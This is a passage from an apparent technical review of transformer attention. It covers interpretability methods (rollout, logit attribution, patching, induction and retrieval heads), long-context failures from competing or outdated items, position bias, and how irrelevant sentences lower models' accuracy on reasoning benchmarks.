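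Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout for models without a causal mask and warned that a mask would bias it towards early tokens. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to masked models and compared it with its own perturbation method, which changes the attention to each input and measures the effect on the output. On the SQuAD question set, rollout had an average precision of 23.1 and the perturbation method 73.7. The adaptation may have put rollout at a disadvantage, but a gap this large is a good reason not to rely on rollout alone for a modern language model.

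### Direct logit attribution, ablation and patching

Direct logit attribution measures how much each component adds to a particular answer. A language model multiplies its final residual stream by a matrix to give each possible next token a number called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a running sum, each logit splits into separate contributions from the heads and feed-forward layers if the final normalisation is held fixed. The last column of the table above shows these contributions for single tokens within a head.

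*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses the same idea. It splits the vector a head writes from each position into a part that points towards the answer and a part that does not. If the head wrote the same vector from every position, the score would reduce to one based on attention weights. Ranking heads by weight alone therefore treats all tokens as if they had the same content.

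The attribution covers only a component's direct contribution. An early head can add nothing directly to the answer's logit and still be essential, because a later head needs its output to form a query or key. Like rollout, the method divides up a single run of the model and does not test what would happen if something in that run changed.

Establishing cause requires an intervention. In ablation, researchers replace a component's output with zero, or with an average, and measure the change in the model's behaviour. If the museum answer becomes wrong when a head's output is set to zero, the answer depended on that head under those conditions. Ablation does not show what information the head provided, and a small effect may mean only that other heads can do the same job.

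Activation patching, or simply patching, tests more specific claims:

1. Run the model on the museum prompt and record one head's output.
2. Run it on a copy of the prompt in which "eight" replaces "nine".
3. Repeat the second run, but insert the head's recorded output from the first.
4. Measure how far the answer moves from "eight" towards "nine".

If the answer changes to "nine", the inserted output caused the change, and the head probably carries information about the current opening time. The result applies to that head, prompt and position. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) reviews several ways to misread such experiments. Zhang and Nanda (2024) showed that results depend on how the two prompts differ and on the metric used to measure the effect. Makelov and colleagues (2023) found that patching part of an activation can change the answer through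 a pathway the model does not normally use.

Jain and Wallace also intervened on their networks when they replaced the attention weights. They showed that the networks did not need those exact weights to make the same prediction. The experiment could not identify which words the networks had used, because the encoder had already combined information from different words.

### Induction and retrieval heads

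Researchers have used these methods to identify heads with fairly specific roles. Induction heads follow a copying rule: if A came before B earlier in the text and A appears again, predict B. In a text that mentions the "Harlow Museum", such a head raises the probability of "Museum" the next time "Harlow" appears. This takes two layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token. At "Museum", it records that "Harlow" came just before.
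2. At the second "Harlow", the induction head's query matches keys that contain this record. It attends to "Museum" and writes that word's content into the residual stream.

The induction head puts its weight on "Museum" because an earlier layer stored information about "Harlow" at that position. A heat map would show which word receives the weight, but not why.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found heads that behave similarly in a model trained to recall codewords. Once the model had learned this skill, the heads attended to the relevant codeword wherever it had appeared, rather than to a fixed position.

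Wu and colleagues (2025) used the term "retrieval heads" for attention heads that copy facts from a long prompt into the answer. They identified these heads by how often a head's largest attention weight fell on the token the model was copying. When they switched these heads off, models failed to retrieve facts and made up answers, while switching off other heads at random had little effect. This ablation is much stronger evidence of the heads' role in retrieval than the weights alone. However, selecting heads by exact copying can miss those that help when the answer is worded differently from the evidence. *Logit-Contribution Scoring* addresses this problem.

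Models that process images and text have attention heads that focus on the part of a picture a question is about. *Gaze Heads* (2026) used six-panel comic strips and asked about each panel in turn. Some heads shifted their attention to the panel in question, while others distributed it in much the same way every time. The paper scored each head's selectivity using raw attention weights, because rescaling them within the image could make a head that placed almost no weight on the picture look perfectly selective.

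### Choosing among rules in context

A standard induction head applies one rule. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) studied how a transformer can choose among several rules based on the input. In their artificial sequences, each symbol depends on the symbol one, two or three steps earlier. This distance, called the lag, is fixed within a sequence but varies between sequences, and the model has to infer it. The probability that one symbol leads to another is the same in every sequence.

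D'Angelo and colleagues worked out by hand how three attention layers can solve the task:

1. At each position, the first layer compares the three possible causes of the current symbol. If the symbols one, two and three steps back would produce it with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, they get weights of 0.125, 0.5 and 0.375.
2. The second layer collects these weights from the whole sequence. It uses three heads that read from different positions, so that evidence for one lag does not mix with evidence for another.
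3. The third layer averages the evidence for each lag and attends to the symbol at the best-supported distance. To predict symbol 11, it reads symbol 10 if the lag is one, symbol 9 if it is two and symbol 8 if it is three.

In the third layer, the weight on the symbol for lag k is

exp(β × average evidence for k) / [sum of the same expression over all lags].

A larger β makes the choice sharper, and trained models learned values large enough to put almost all the weight on one symbol.

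The hand-built network predicted about as well as a statistical method that picks the most likely lag. Transformers trained from scratch did equally well, and the attention patterns in their first and third layers nearly matched those of the hand-built network. The second layer differed somewhat, probably because there are many valid ways to collect the evidence. Two-layer models failed with every combination of heads the researchers tried, and adding layers beyond three did not help.

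This is good evidence that attention can weigh past evidence before it selects a token. The proof that the correct lag has the highest average evidence covers only special cases, though experiments support the general claim. The models also had no feed-forward layers and processed sequences of 128 symbols from a five-symbol alphabet, so the results do not establish that large language models use the same circuit.

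### Why a head attends where it does

Several recent studies explain individual scores by breaking the query and key into features. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that often corresponds to something recognisable, such as "time of day". Researchers find features with a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that learns to describe each vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes a score as a sum over pairs of features:

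score = sum over all pairs of (strength of query feature i × strength of key feature j × match between i and j) + bias terms

The match depends only on the head's query and key matrices, so one can calculate it without running the model.

Suppose the query in the museum example has a feature for "asks about an opening time" with strength 2. "Nine" and "ten" both have a "time of day" feature with strength 3, and the match between this feature and the query feature is 0.3. This adds 2 × 3 × 0.3 = 1.8 to each score. "Nine" also has a "current" feature that adds 0.2, and "ten" has a "past" feature that subtracts 0.8. The totals are 2 and 1, as in the first such example. "Time of day" contributes the most to each score, but it adds the same amount to both. Since softmax depends only on the differences between scores, the other two features explain why "nine" gets more weight than "ten".

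Searching every pair of query and key features is laborious with real feature dictionaries. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) used 24,576 features for GPT-2 small, which gives about 600 million possible pairs. For each output feature, it kept the 100 key features that contributed most through the value and output matrices, then the 100 best-matching query features for each of those. It then searched the resulting 10,000 pairs for the most important ones. This method can miss a pair that contributes little each time but occurs often.

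*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further so that fewer heads and connections are active. In one example, the model had to map a group of words to its opposite. Features for "large" and "opposite" accounted for a connection between two positions that carried the information the model needed to answer.

A head's attention can depend on more than content. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) placed pixel-identical copies of a zebra in one image and examined a head in DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta. The patches of each copy attended to a different place. Appearance alone could not explain this, so the study looked in the keys for location information that a query could use to select a region.

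### When a head's role does not transfer

A convincing description of an attention head should also predict what the head's output does in a new prompt. Quirke tested this in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short problems about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times.

In Alibaba's Qwen2.5, switching off five attention heads made the right answer about 6.5 times less likely on time problems and at most 1.6 times less likely on other kinds of problem. A simple classifier could extract information about the task from the heads' outputs. Restoring the leading head's original output while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. These results suggest that the head supplies information about which calculation to perform.

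Quirke then moved the head's output from a prompt that asked for addition into a matching one that asked for subtraction. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same calculation. The head therefore carried broader information about the prompt, not a specific instruction to add. All eight heads or groups of heads that passed the restoration test in Quirke's main table failed to transfer the calculation.

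Some part of the models may still carry such an instruction despite these failures. A similar method transferred a known task signal into a prompt that did not specify the task, raising success from 26.7% to 80%, but the same signal could not override an explicit instruction to do the opposite. The instruction might lie in a combination of heads or in the feed-forward layers. The transfer tests also covered only about half of the planned pairings of model and problem type.

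Other roles appear more stable. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same head roles in four models under two prompt orders, though more clearly in some models. Finding similar heads in a reordered prompt is an easier test than Quirke's, because a head's output does not have to work in a prompt with a different request.

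## How similar items compete for attention in long inputs

Language models generally become less accurate as their inputs grow, a problem researchers now call context rot. This may happen because of the length itself, because the relevant evidence is in a position that the model uses poorly, or because other parts of the input compete with that evidence.

In *Lost in the Middle*, Nelson Liu and colleagues (2023) moved the document containing the answer to different positions among other documents. Models such as GPT-3.5 were more accurate when it was near the start or end than in the middle. The RULER tests (2024) found that models could use much less text than their makers advertised. NoLiMa (2025) removed the words that the question and the evidence shared, so that a question about the museum might be "When can visitors come in?", and accuracy fell faster with length. Hong, Troynikov and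 Huber (2025) named this decline with length in *Context Rot*, a report on 18 frontier models.

Yinuo Liu (2026) points out in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that the longer inputs in all of these studies also had different content. The studies therefore cannot separate the effect of length from that of competition.

### Neutral filler and competing statements

Liu's experiment separates the effect of similar items from the effect of length. Each text contained one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the river's code. The rest of the text was either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or statements in the same format, each about a noun drawn at random from a list of 51. Both versions were the same length and had the statement containing the answer in the same position.

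Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed 96% to 100% accurate on texts of up to 32,000 tokens with neutral filler, but was only 11% to 21% accurate between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens with competing statements. Liu also tested four other open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Three handled neutral filler about as well up to 4,000 tokens, while the fourth, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 91% accuracy at 2,048.

Because the nouns were random, some of the competing statements gave the river a different code, and these caused most of the drop in accuracy. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were 97% to 100% accurate without any such statement and 25% to 52% accurate with at least one. Statements about other nouns did very little harm. When Liu inserted up to five of them, their number explained at most 0.3% of the variance in the models' loss.

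Loss here is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the correct code's probability fell from its value with a short prompt, so halving the probability gives a loss of 0.69. The second column below shows how the loss grew for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens. The third shows ln(1 + number of rivals), the loss of a reader who finds every code given for the river and divides the probability equally among them.

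| Rivals | Measured loss | Loss from an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |
| 6 or more | 3.45 | at least 1.95 |

The third column matters because, as Liu describes the task, nothing in it distinguishes the correct code from its rivals, so if a text gives the river two codes, no reader could tell which one counts as correct. A model that gives one code, perhaps the last, a higher probability than the others has a higher average loss than a model that splits its probability equally, because a confident wrong guess raises the loss more than a confident right guess lowers it. The measured losses are therefore compatible with a model that finds every code and gives one a higher probability. At 32,000 tokens, texts had an average of about 50 rivals, and an equal split among 51 codes gives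 a loss of 3.9, not far below the measured 4.76.

Liu also measured how much attention the evidence received from the eight heads that attended to it most in the short prompt. Over 126,473 trials on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of this attention weight explained 35% to 58% of the variance in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B did well until the weight fell to about 0.35, roughly half its value in a short prompt, and then failed abruptly.

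This shows that attention predicts which code the model will give, but not that attention causes the error, because Liu did not change the weights. Attention also predicts much less when the text contains no rivals and the question has only one answer. Losses were small in those texts, and attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance. Every text of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival, so the effect of a long list of merely similar statements remains unmeasured.

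The result for neutral filler is more certain. On one synthetic task, at least one small model retrieves a single fact almost as well with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler as without it.

### When the filler is invisible

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They split short problems into evidence and a question and put filler between them. In one experiment, they masked the filler so that no later token could attend to it, but left the question in its distant position. The models could then attend to the same text as in the short problem, yet did much worse.

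| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | With 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler | With 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| MMLU | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Neither dispersion nor competition can explain these losses, since the masked tokens received no weight. Du and colleagues concluded that length alone does harm.

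Liu repeated the masking on MMLU and also found a loss of 11 to 18 points with longer filler. But in the river task, masking the filler did far more harm than leaving it visible. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 96% to 99% accurate when it could attend to the neutral filler and 48% to 54% accurate when it could not. Masking leaves the question tens of thousands of positions after the evidence, with almost nothing to attend to in between. Models never encounter such gaps in training, so the test may measure how they respond to an unusual arrangement of positions instead of the effect of length.

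Du and colleagues also used blank spaces as filler. Even with the evidence directly before the question, 30,000 spaces lowered accuracy by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. The larger commercial models they tested were generally steadier. With 30,000 spaces between the evidence and the question, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and Gemini 2.0 gained 6. But a long run of spaces is not neutral filler. Liu's small Qwen model scored 59.1% on MMLU without filler. With 4,096 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% when the filler was ordinary neutral text, 53.9% when it was masked text and 36.0% when it was spaces.

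The experiment that best supports Du and colleagues used visible essays as filler. With 30,000 tokens of essays, Llama could recite the evidence and question word for word for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%. The recitation and the answers came from separate runs, so the model may not have used the evidence equally well in both. Liu's neutral-text test on MMLU stopped at 4,096 tokens, which is too short to settle the matter. Length may well harm reasoning more than it harms retrieval of a single fact.

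The results of a simple remedy are consistent with this interpretation. Du and colleagues asked a model to copy out the relevant passages, then gave it only those passages and the question in a new prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essay filler in the original input, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. The remedy both shortens the input and removes competing text, and it works only if the model copies out the right passages.

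### Why more distractors require a larger lead

Competition would become harder with length even if the added text were no more similar to the evidence than before. Suppose each distractor's score is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The chance that one score exceeds a high value t is roughly exp(−t²/2σ²). Among N distractors, the expected number above t is therefore about

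N × exp(−t²/2σ²).

The highest score is near the value of t at which this number falls to one. Solving for t gives

t ≈ σ√(2 ln N).

With σ = 1, this is 3.0 for a hundred distractors, 4.3 for ten thousand and 5.3 for a million. The typical highest score is about half a unit lower, because the formula leaves out slower-growing terms. The growth is slow but has no limit, so in a long enough input some distractor will by chance score higher than evidence with a fixed score.

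In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on accuracy from this. They assume that a model can only guess when the evidence receives less than a certain share of the attention weight. If that share is a half, a single distractor with a higher score than the evidence makes the model guess. For evidence 3 standard deviations above the average distractor, the chance that none of N distractors scores higher is 0.99865ᴺ, which is 87% for a hundred distractors, 26% for a thousand and practically zero for ten thousand.

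Beating the highest distractor is still not enough, because softmax compares the evidence with all the others combined. For half the weight at a temperature of 1, the evidence needs a score of about

- ln N + σ²/2, if σ is below √(2 ln N)
- σ√(2 ln N), if σ is above it.

With ten thousand distractors and σ = 1, the first line applies, and the evidence needs a score of about 9.7 even though the highest distractor scores about 4. The main obstacle is the combined weight of thousands of ordinary distractors, as in the dispersion argument. When scores vary more widely, the few highest ones take most of the weight and the second line applies.

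In *Beyond Multiplicity Correction*, Park (2026) derives these thresholds from a model in statistical physics and extends them to distractors that resemble one another. Suppose a text describes the museum's copper roof in a hundred slightly different sentences. Their scores would tend to rise and fall together, giving fewer independent chances of a very high score. For a fixed number of distractors, greater similarity among them therefore lowers their expected combined weight, measured on a logarithmic scale. Adding ninety-nine such sentences to a text that had only one raises the combined weight, because each sentence adds some.

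One way to correct for repetition is to divide each sentence's weight by the number of sentences in its group. Park proves that this removes the advantage a group gets from its size, but sentences can still score high by chance. Averaging the scores within each group before softmax evens out those chance differences. If scores within a large group have a correlation of 0.64, the evidence needs a score only √0.64, or 0.8, times as high with averaging as with the first correction, when each method uses its best temperature. But in a test with real sentences, averaging sometimes discarded useful evidence when a relevant group contained several matching items.

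Real scores need not follow a bell curve, and Ghaffari and colleagues' behavioural tests only weakly support the theory. They hid a fact and several decoys among sentences from a novel and asked GPT-4o for the fact. It was right in all 10 trials with 100 surrounding sentences and in 8 of 10 at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. Two errors in ten trials are too few to establish a trend. The theory predicts that accuracy will keep falling if the number of effective distractors keeps growing, but most of the added sentences were ordinary prose, so that number may have stayed about the same.

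### The first few close matches

Several experiments compare different distractors at a fixed input length, using tasks with only one correct answer. Ghaffari and colleagues gave models 300 records, about 20,000 tokens, and asked for a detail from one of them. Claude Sonnet 4 answered every question correctly when the other records were unrelated filler, but only 88.9% when they had the same format and described different entities. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 100% to 96.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Similar names did less harm than a shared format, since Claude answered every question correctly when the other records shared a surname with the right one.

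In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) kept the number of passages fixed and their length nearly constant. When they replaced the passages that a search system ranked highest with lower-ranked ones, models found the answer more often. None of the replaced passages contained the answer, so their similarity to the question must have made the answer harder to find.

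In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) report that the first few distractors, passages on the topic of the question that do not contain the answer, cause most of the fall in accuracy. They filled inputs of up to 128,000 tokens with passages and varied the share that were distractors. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, raising that share from zero to 10% caused 58% of the total fall in accuracy. If every added distractor had done equal harm, this figure would have been 10%.

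Softmax can produce this pattern. Suppose the right passage scores 9, an on-topic distractor 8 and filler 1, and each input has a hundred distractors:

| On-topic distractors | Filler passages | Weight on the right passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.03 |

The first ten on-topic passages draw most of the attention weight away from the passage that contains the answer, and ninety more reduce it only a little further. A filter that removes half of those hundred passages therefore barely helps. Gao and colleagues found that accuracy recovered substantially only when almost none remained.

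They also found that filtering helped mainly by making the input shorter. The softmax calculation does not predict this. Filler with a score of 1 gets almost no weight, so deleting an on-topic passage should help no more than replacing it with filler. The result suggests that length itself affects performance in these tasks, contrary to what Liu found with a single short fact.

### Old values that return

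Some competing items are only out of date, like the museum's old opening time, so a reader can tell from the text which answer is right. In flip-flop tasks, the simplest form of this problem, a model reads a sequence that stores a bit and may overwrite it several times, then has to report the latest value. Psychologists call the human version proactive interference, in which earlier learning disrupts recall of later material. Wang and Sun (2025), as summarised by Liu, found that language models' accuracy fell towards zero roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of updates.

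Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, investigated whether models that give an outdated value have lost the current one or still retain it but select the old one. In a simple test, they gave a variable a series of new values among unrelated lines and asked Qwen2.5-7B for the latest. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the same variable. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on equally long texts without updates, so the old values caused the errors. GPT-4o handled more updates, but after 256 updates it gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, even when it reasoned briefly before answering. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly.

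The researchers then trained a simple classifier to read the current value from the model's final layer. In conversations where the model had answered with an old value, the classifier gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama. A classifier trained on shuffled labels gave it only 3% to 6%. The information was still present when the model answered wrongly, although a classifier can read information that the model does not use.

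Attention helps explain the wrong selection. Guo and colleagues measured the old values' share of the combined attention on old and current values. After adjusting for prompt length, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher in Qwen's failures than in its correct answers. Several old values can together receive more attention than the current one, even if each receives less. If the museum prompt gave three earlier opening times, each scoring 1 below "nine", each would have 0.37 times the weight of "nine", and together they would have 1.10 times its weight.

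Patching gave causal evidence for this account. The researchers paired each of 120 failed prompts with a version in which the earlier values belonged to other variables, so that they no longer competed. Patching the old values' keys from the successful run into the failed one closed 49% of the gap between the two runs in how strongly the model favoured the current value over the old one. Patching the current value's key moved the answer further towards the old value.

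Another test added a constant β to the current value's attention score in selected heads and subtracted β from the scores of the old values. This multiplies the ratio of the current value's weight to each old value's weight by e²ᵝ, so with β = 1, "nine" would go from 2.7 times the weight of "ten" to 20 times. The table compares this change with a reminder that states the current value just before the question.

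| Model | Unchanged | Adjusted attention | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7% | 88.6% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.4% | 81.4% | 98.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.1% | 91.9% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.5% | 41.7% | 98.5% |

The researchers varied β with the input for the first four models but fixed it for Qwen2.5-14B, where the method barely worked. Adjusting random heads or positions did not produce comparable gains, so the improvement depends on where the added attention goes. The method is not a general remedy, because a separate program must first identify the current value, and that program could then give the answer itself.

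Newer models fail on harder versions of the problem. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots, then asked models what a slot contained at the end. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though the output limit cut off nine of Opus's answers. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given the final contents directly. The updates in these logs form a long chain in which each depends on earlier ones, so a mistake at any step could produce a wrong answer. The results show that the models lose track of the current state, but they don't establish that attention to an old value is the cause.

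### Position bias before and after training

Position bias can also determine which of two similar items gets more attention. One cause of this bias is the causal mask, which gives early tokens more paths to the end of the text. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) argues that the mask and the residual connections produce a U-shaped bias toward the beginning and end of the input even before training.

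In an untrained transformer, queries and keys are random, so each token gives roughly equal weight to itself and every token before it. Suppose there are four tokens, and consider how much each one contributes to the last position. After one layer, each contributes a quarter. In the second layer, the last token again averages over all four positions, but the first token's content is now in all four, while the last token's content is only in its own. The first token's share is therefore

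¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 0.52,

while the last token's is ¼ × ¼ = 0.06. Residual connections restore the last token's influence. The final row below assumes that each layer's output is half the old vector and half the attention average.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two layers, attention only | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
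| Two layers with residual connections | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

Chowdhury derived the general formula and compared its predictions with measurements from an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model. The predicted and measured curves, which show how strongly a small change in each input token affects the final vector, had a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing the rotary position embeddings made almost no difference. Random queries and keys have no preferred direction, so rotating them does not change their dot products on average.

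The trained model still had the U-shape, with added spikes at the boundaries between documents. This is weaker evidence than the match before training, because a trained model could have a similar curve for other reasons. The curve also measures sensitivity rather than accuracy. In the untrained network, the peak at the end covers only the last token, whereas the models in *Lost in the Middle* did well with whole documents near the end. Chowdhury suggests that training spreads this peak to earlier tokens, and does not claim that the bias is impossible to overcome.

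Other accounts give training and position encoding a larger role. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) combines the causal mask, residual connections and position encoding in a version of attention rollout. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, this version's error in predicting the measured influence of input tokens was about 85% lower than that of rollout with fixed or no residual connections. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) argues that training determines which positions gain or lose influence, while residual connections separately favour recent ones.

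Rotary embeddings do not always favour recent tokens either. Guo and colleagues show that when two values have the same content, the difference between their scores is a sum of waves that depend on distance. This difference can be negative, so the newer value may score lower than the older one because of its position alone.

Hsieh and colleagues (2024), whose work Chowdhury describes, found more direct evidence that position bias affects answers. They estimated the part of a model's attention that depended only on position and removed it, and the model then made better use of documents in the middle of the input.

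Position matters most when two items have similar scores, because a small bonus for position can then reverse their order. Guo and colleagues tested this with conversations in which a speaker mentioned an old preference again and said it was no longer current. When they moved that remark closer to the question without changing its wording, Qwen2.5-7B answered with the old preference 36.7% of the time instead of 14.8%. GPT-4o never did so in either version.

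## How irrelevant text changes an answer

A distractor can lower accuracy even when it contains no alternative answer, as with the sentence about the museum's copper roof. Much of the research on such distractors uses school arithmetic problems, where it is easy to check that an added sentence leaves the answer unchanged.

### One extra sentence in a maths problem

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built a benchmark called GSM-IC from 100 school maths problems. One of them, slightly reworded, is:

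*A bar of soap costs Maria $8 and lasts her two months. How much will she spend on soap in a year?*

Maria needs six bars, so the answer is $48, which OpenAI's Codex model gave. The version with a distractor has one more sentence:

*A bar of soap costs Maria $8 and lasts her two months. Every ten months, her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser. How much will Maria spend on soap in a year?*

Codex then answered $96 when it reasoned step by step, multiplying the price by twelve as if a bar lasted one month. When it first split the problem into smaller questions, it answered $960, multiplying the price by the neighbour's ten months and then by twelve. The $96 calculation does not use the neighbour's ten months, so a distractor can disrupt the reasoning without supplying any of the numbers.

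Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, then wrote many different distractors for each. When these were added, Codex's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning fell from 95.0% to 72.4%. Distractors on the same topic as the problem lowered accuracy more (to 63.1%) than those on another topic (to 80.7%), and mentioning a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem lowered it more than naming a stranger. The size of the number in the distractor mattered less.

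The researchers also tried several simple remedies. The table gives Codex's results on a sample of 4,000 problems with distractors, about 40 versions of each original problem.

| Method | Average accuracy | Originals solved in every version |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 72.4% | 6% |
| With an instruction to ignore irrelevant information | 77.8% | 15% |
| With a worked example that contains a distractor | 76.8% | 14% |
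| With both | 78.1% | 17% |
| Majority vote over 20 attempts | 88.1% | 30% |

The last column is a demanding measure, because a single mistake in 40 versions counts as a failure. The instruction and the worked example changed accuracy on ordinary problems by no more than 1.5 points. Voting helped the most, but it takes twenty times as much computation.

GSM-IC is now mainly of historical interest. Gema, Hägele and colleagues found in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) that models that reason at length before answering kept high accuracy on GSM-IC, so newer tests use harder problems or more distractors.

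### Varying the number of distractors

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a benchmark that controls the number of distractors and the number of steps in the solution. A program first generates a network of quantities that depend on one another. For example, a campus might have three supermarkets, and a science park might have one more than the campus. If the question is about the science park, the program can add distractors such as the number of shops at another campus. Some distractors depend on quantities that the solution needs, which makes them look like part of the solution.

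Yang and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each combination of distractor count and step count. As the number of distractors rose from 1 to 15, the share of five-step problems solved with every step correct fell from 43% to 19% for xAI's Grok 3 and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. The accuracy of the final answers also fell but stayed higher, so these figures overstate how often a user would get a wrong answer.

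Distractors did more harm on problems that took more steps to solve. Yang and colleagues described the error rate as roughly proportional to a power of the number of distractors. For Grok 3, the exponent was 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step ones. The formula fits only loosely, because an exponent of 0.49 would make errors almost four times as common with 15 distractors as with one, but the error rate on five-step problems rose only from 57% to 81%.

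### Whether longer reasoning helps

A model that reasons for longer has more chances both to notice that a sentence is irrelevant and to use it anyway. Gema and colleagues tested this with questions that are trivial without the irrelevant sentences. A prompt might begin "You have an apple and an orange", continue with one to five statements about probabilities, and end by asking how many fruits you have, which is always two.

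The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one experiment, they told the model how much to reason. In the other, they let the model decide, collected five responses to each question, and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. When the distractors were snippets of code, accuracy fell to about 80%. In its written reasoning, the model often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

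With five distractors, DeepSeek's R1 was right in about 70% of its shortest responses and 30% of its longest. But its accuracy did not fall this way when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves, so confusion may have caused the long responses rather than the reverse. The evidence that longer reasoning reduces accuracy is stronger for Claude Opus 4, which got worse in both experiments, although telling a model to think hard may also signal that a question is difficult.

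OpenAI's o3 was steadier on the probability questions, perhaps because its reasoning was shorter. When the distractors were code, more reasoning improved its accuracy in the experiment where the amount of reasoning was set. But when the distractors imitated famous paradoxes, o3 did worse with fewer distractors than with more. Gema and colleagues suggest that a familiar-looking puzzle led the model to treat an easy question as a hard one, and extra distractors made the puzzle less recognisable.

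### Results from 2026

Irrelevant text still lowers reasoning models' accuracy on hard problems. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without a passage that looked relevant but was not needed. The passages, typically 37 words long, lowered average accuracy from 58.7% to 46.4%. Of the 38 models, 37 did worse, and Claude Sonnet 4 was practically unchanged.

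Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy when the distractor was added as models with no reasoning mode. This is good evidence against a large benefit from reasoning, though a small one is still possible. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points with or without the distractor, so it did not help the models ignore the distractor.

The errors seem to arise early, when a model classifies the problem. When Akimitsu asked for explanations, the distractor lowered the share of responses with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the share of answers that followed from the model's own reasoning barely changed, from 85.9% to 84.6%. Models also rated the problems with distractors as easier. Models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer, so a majority vote cannot correct it.

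Akimitsu has not published the problems, in order to keep them out of training data, but other researchers can request them. Until someone else examines the added passages, the finding depends on Akimitsu's judgement that they are irrelevant.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) used less carefully matched text on a wider range of tasks. The researchers added a random document, a random conversation or a passage written to resemble the question. The tasks included AIME, a school mathematics competition; GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; and a retail test that simulates customer service with software tools.

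| Test and model | No distractor | Random document | Random conversation | Question-like passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| AIME, gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| GPQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| GPQA, gpt-oss-120b | 78.2% | 75.3% | 65.9% | 73.2% |
| Retail, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.8% | 70.4% | 40.0% | 25.2% |
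| Retail, gpt-oss-120b | 67.8% | 56.9% | 32.2% | 25.4% |

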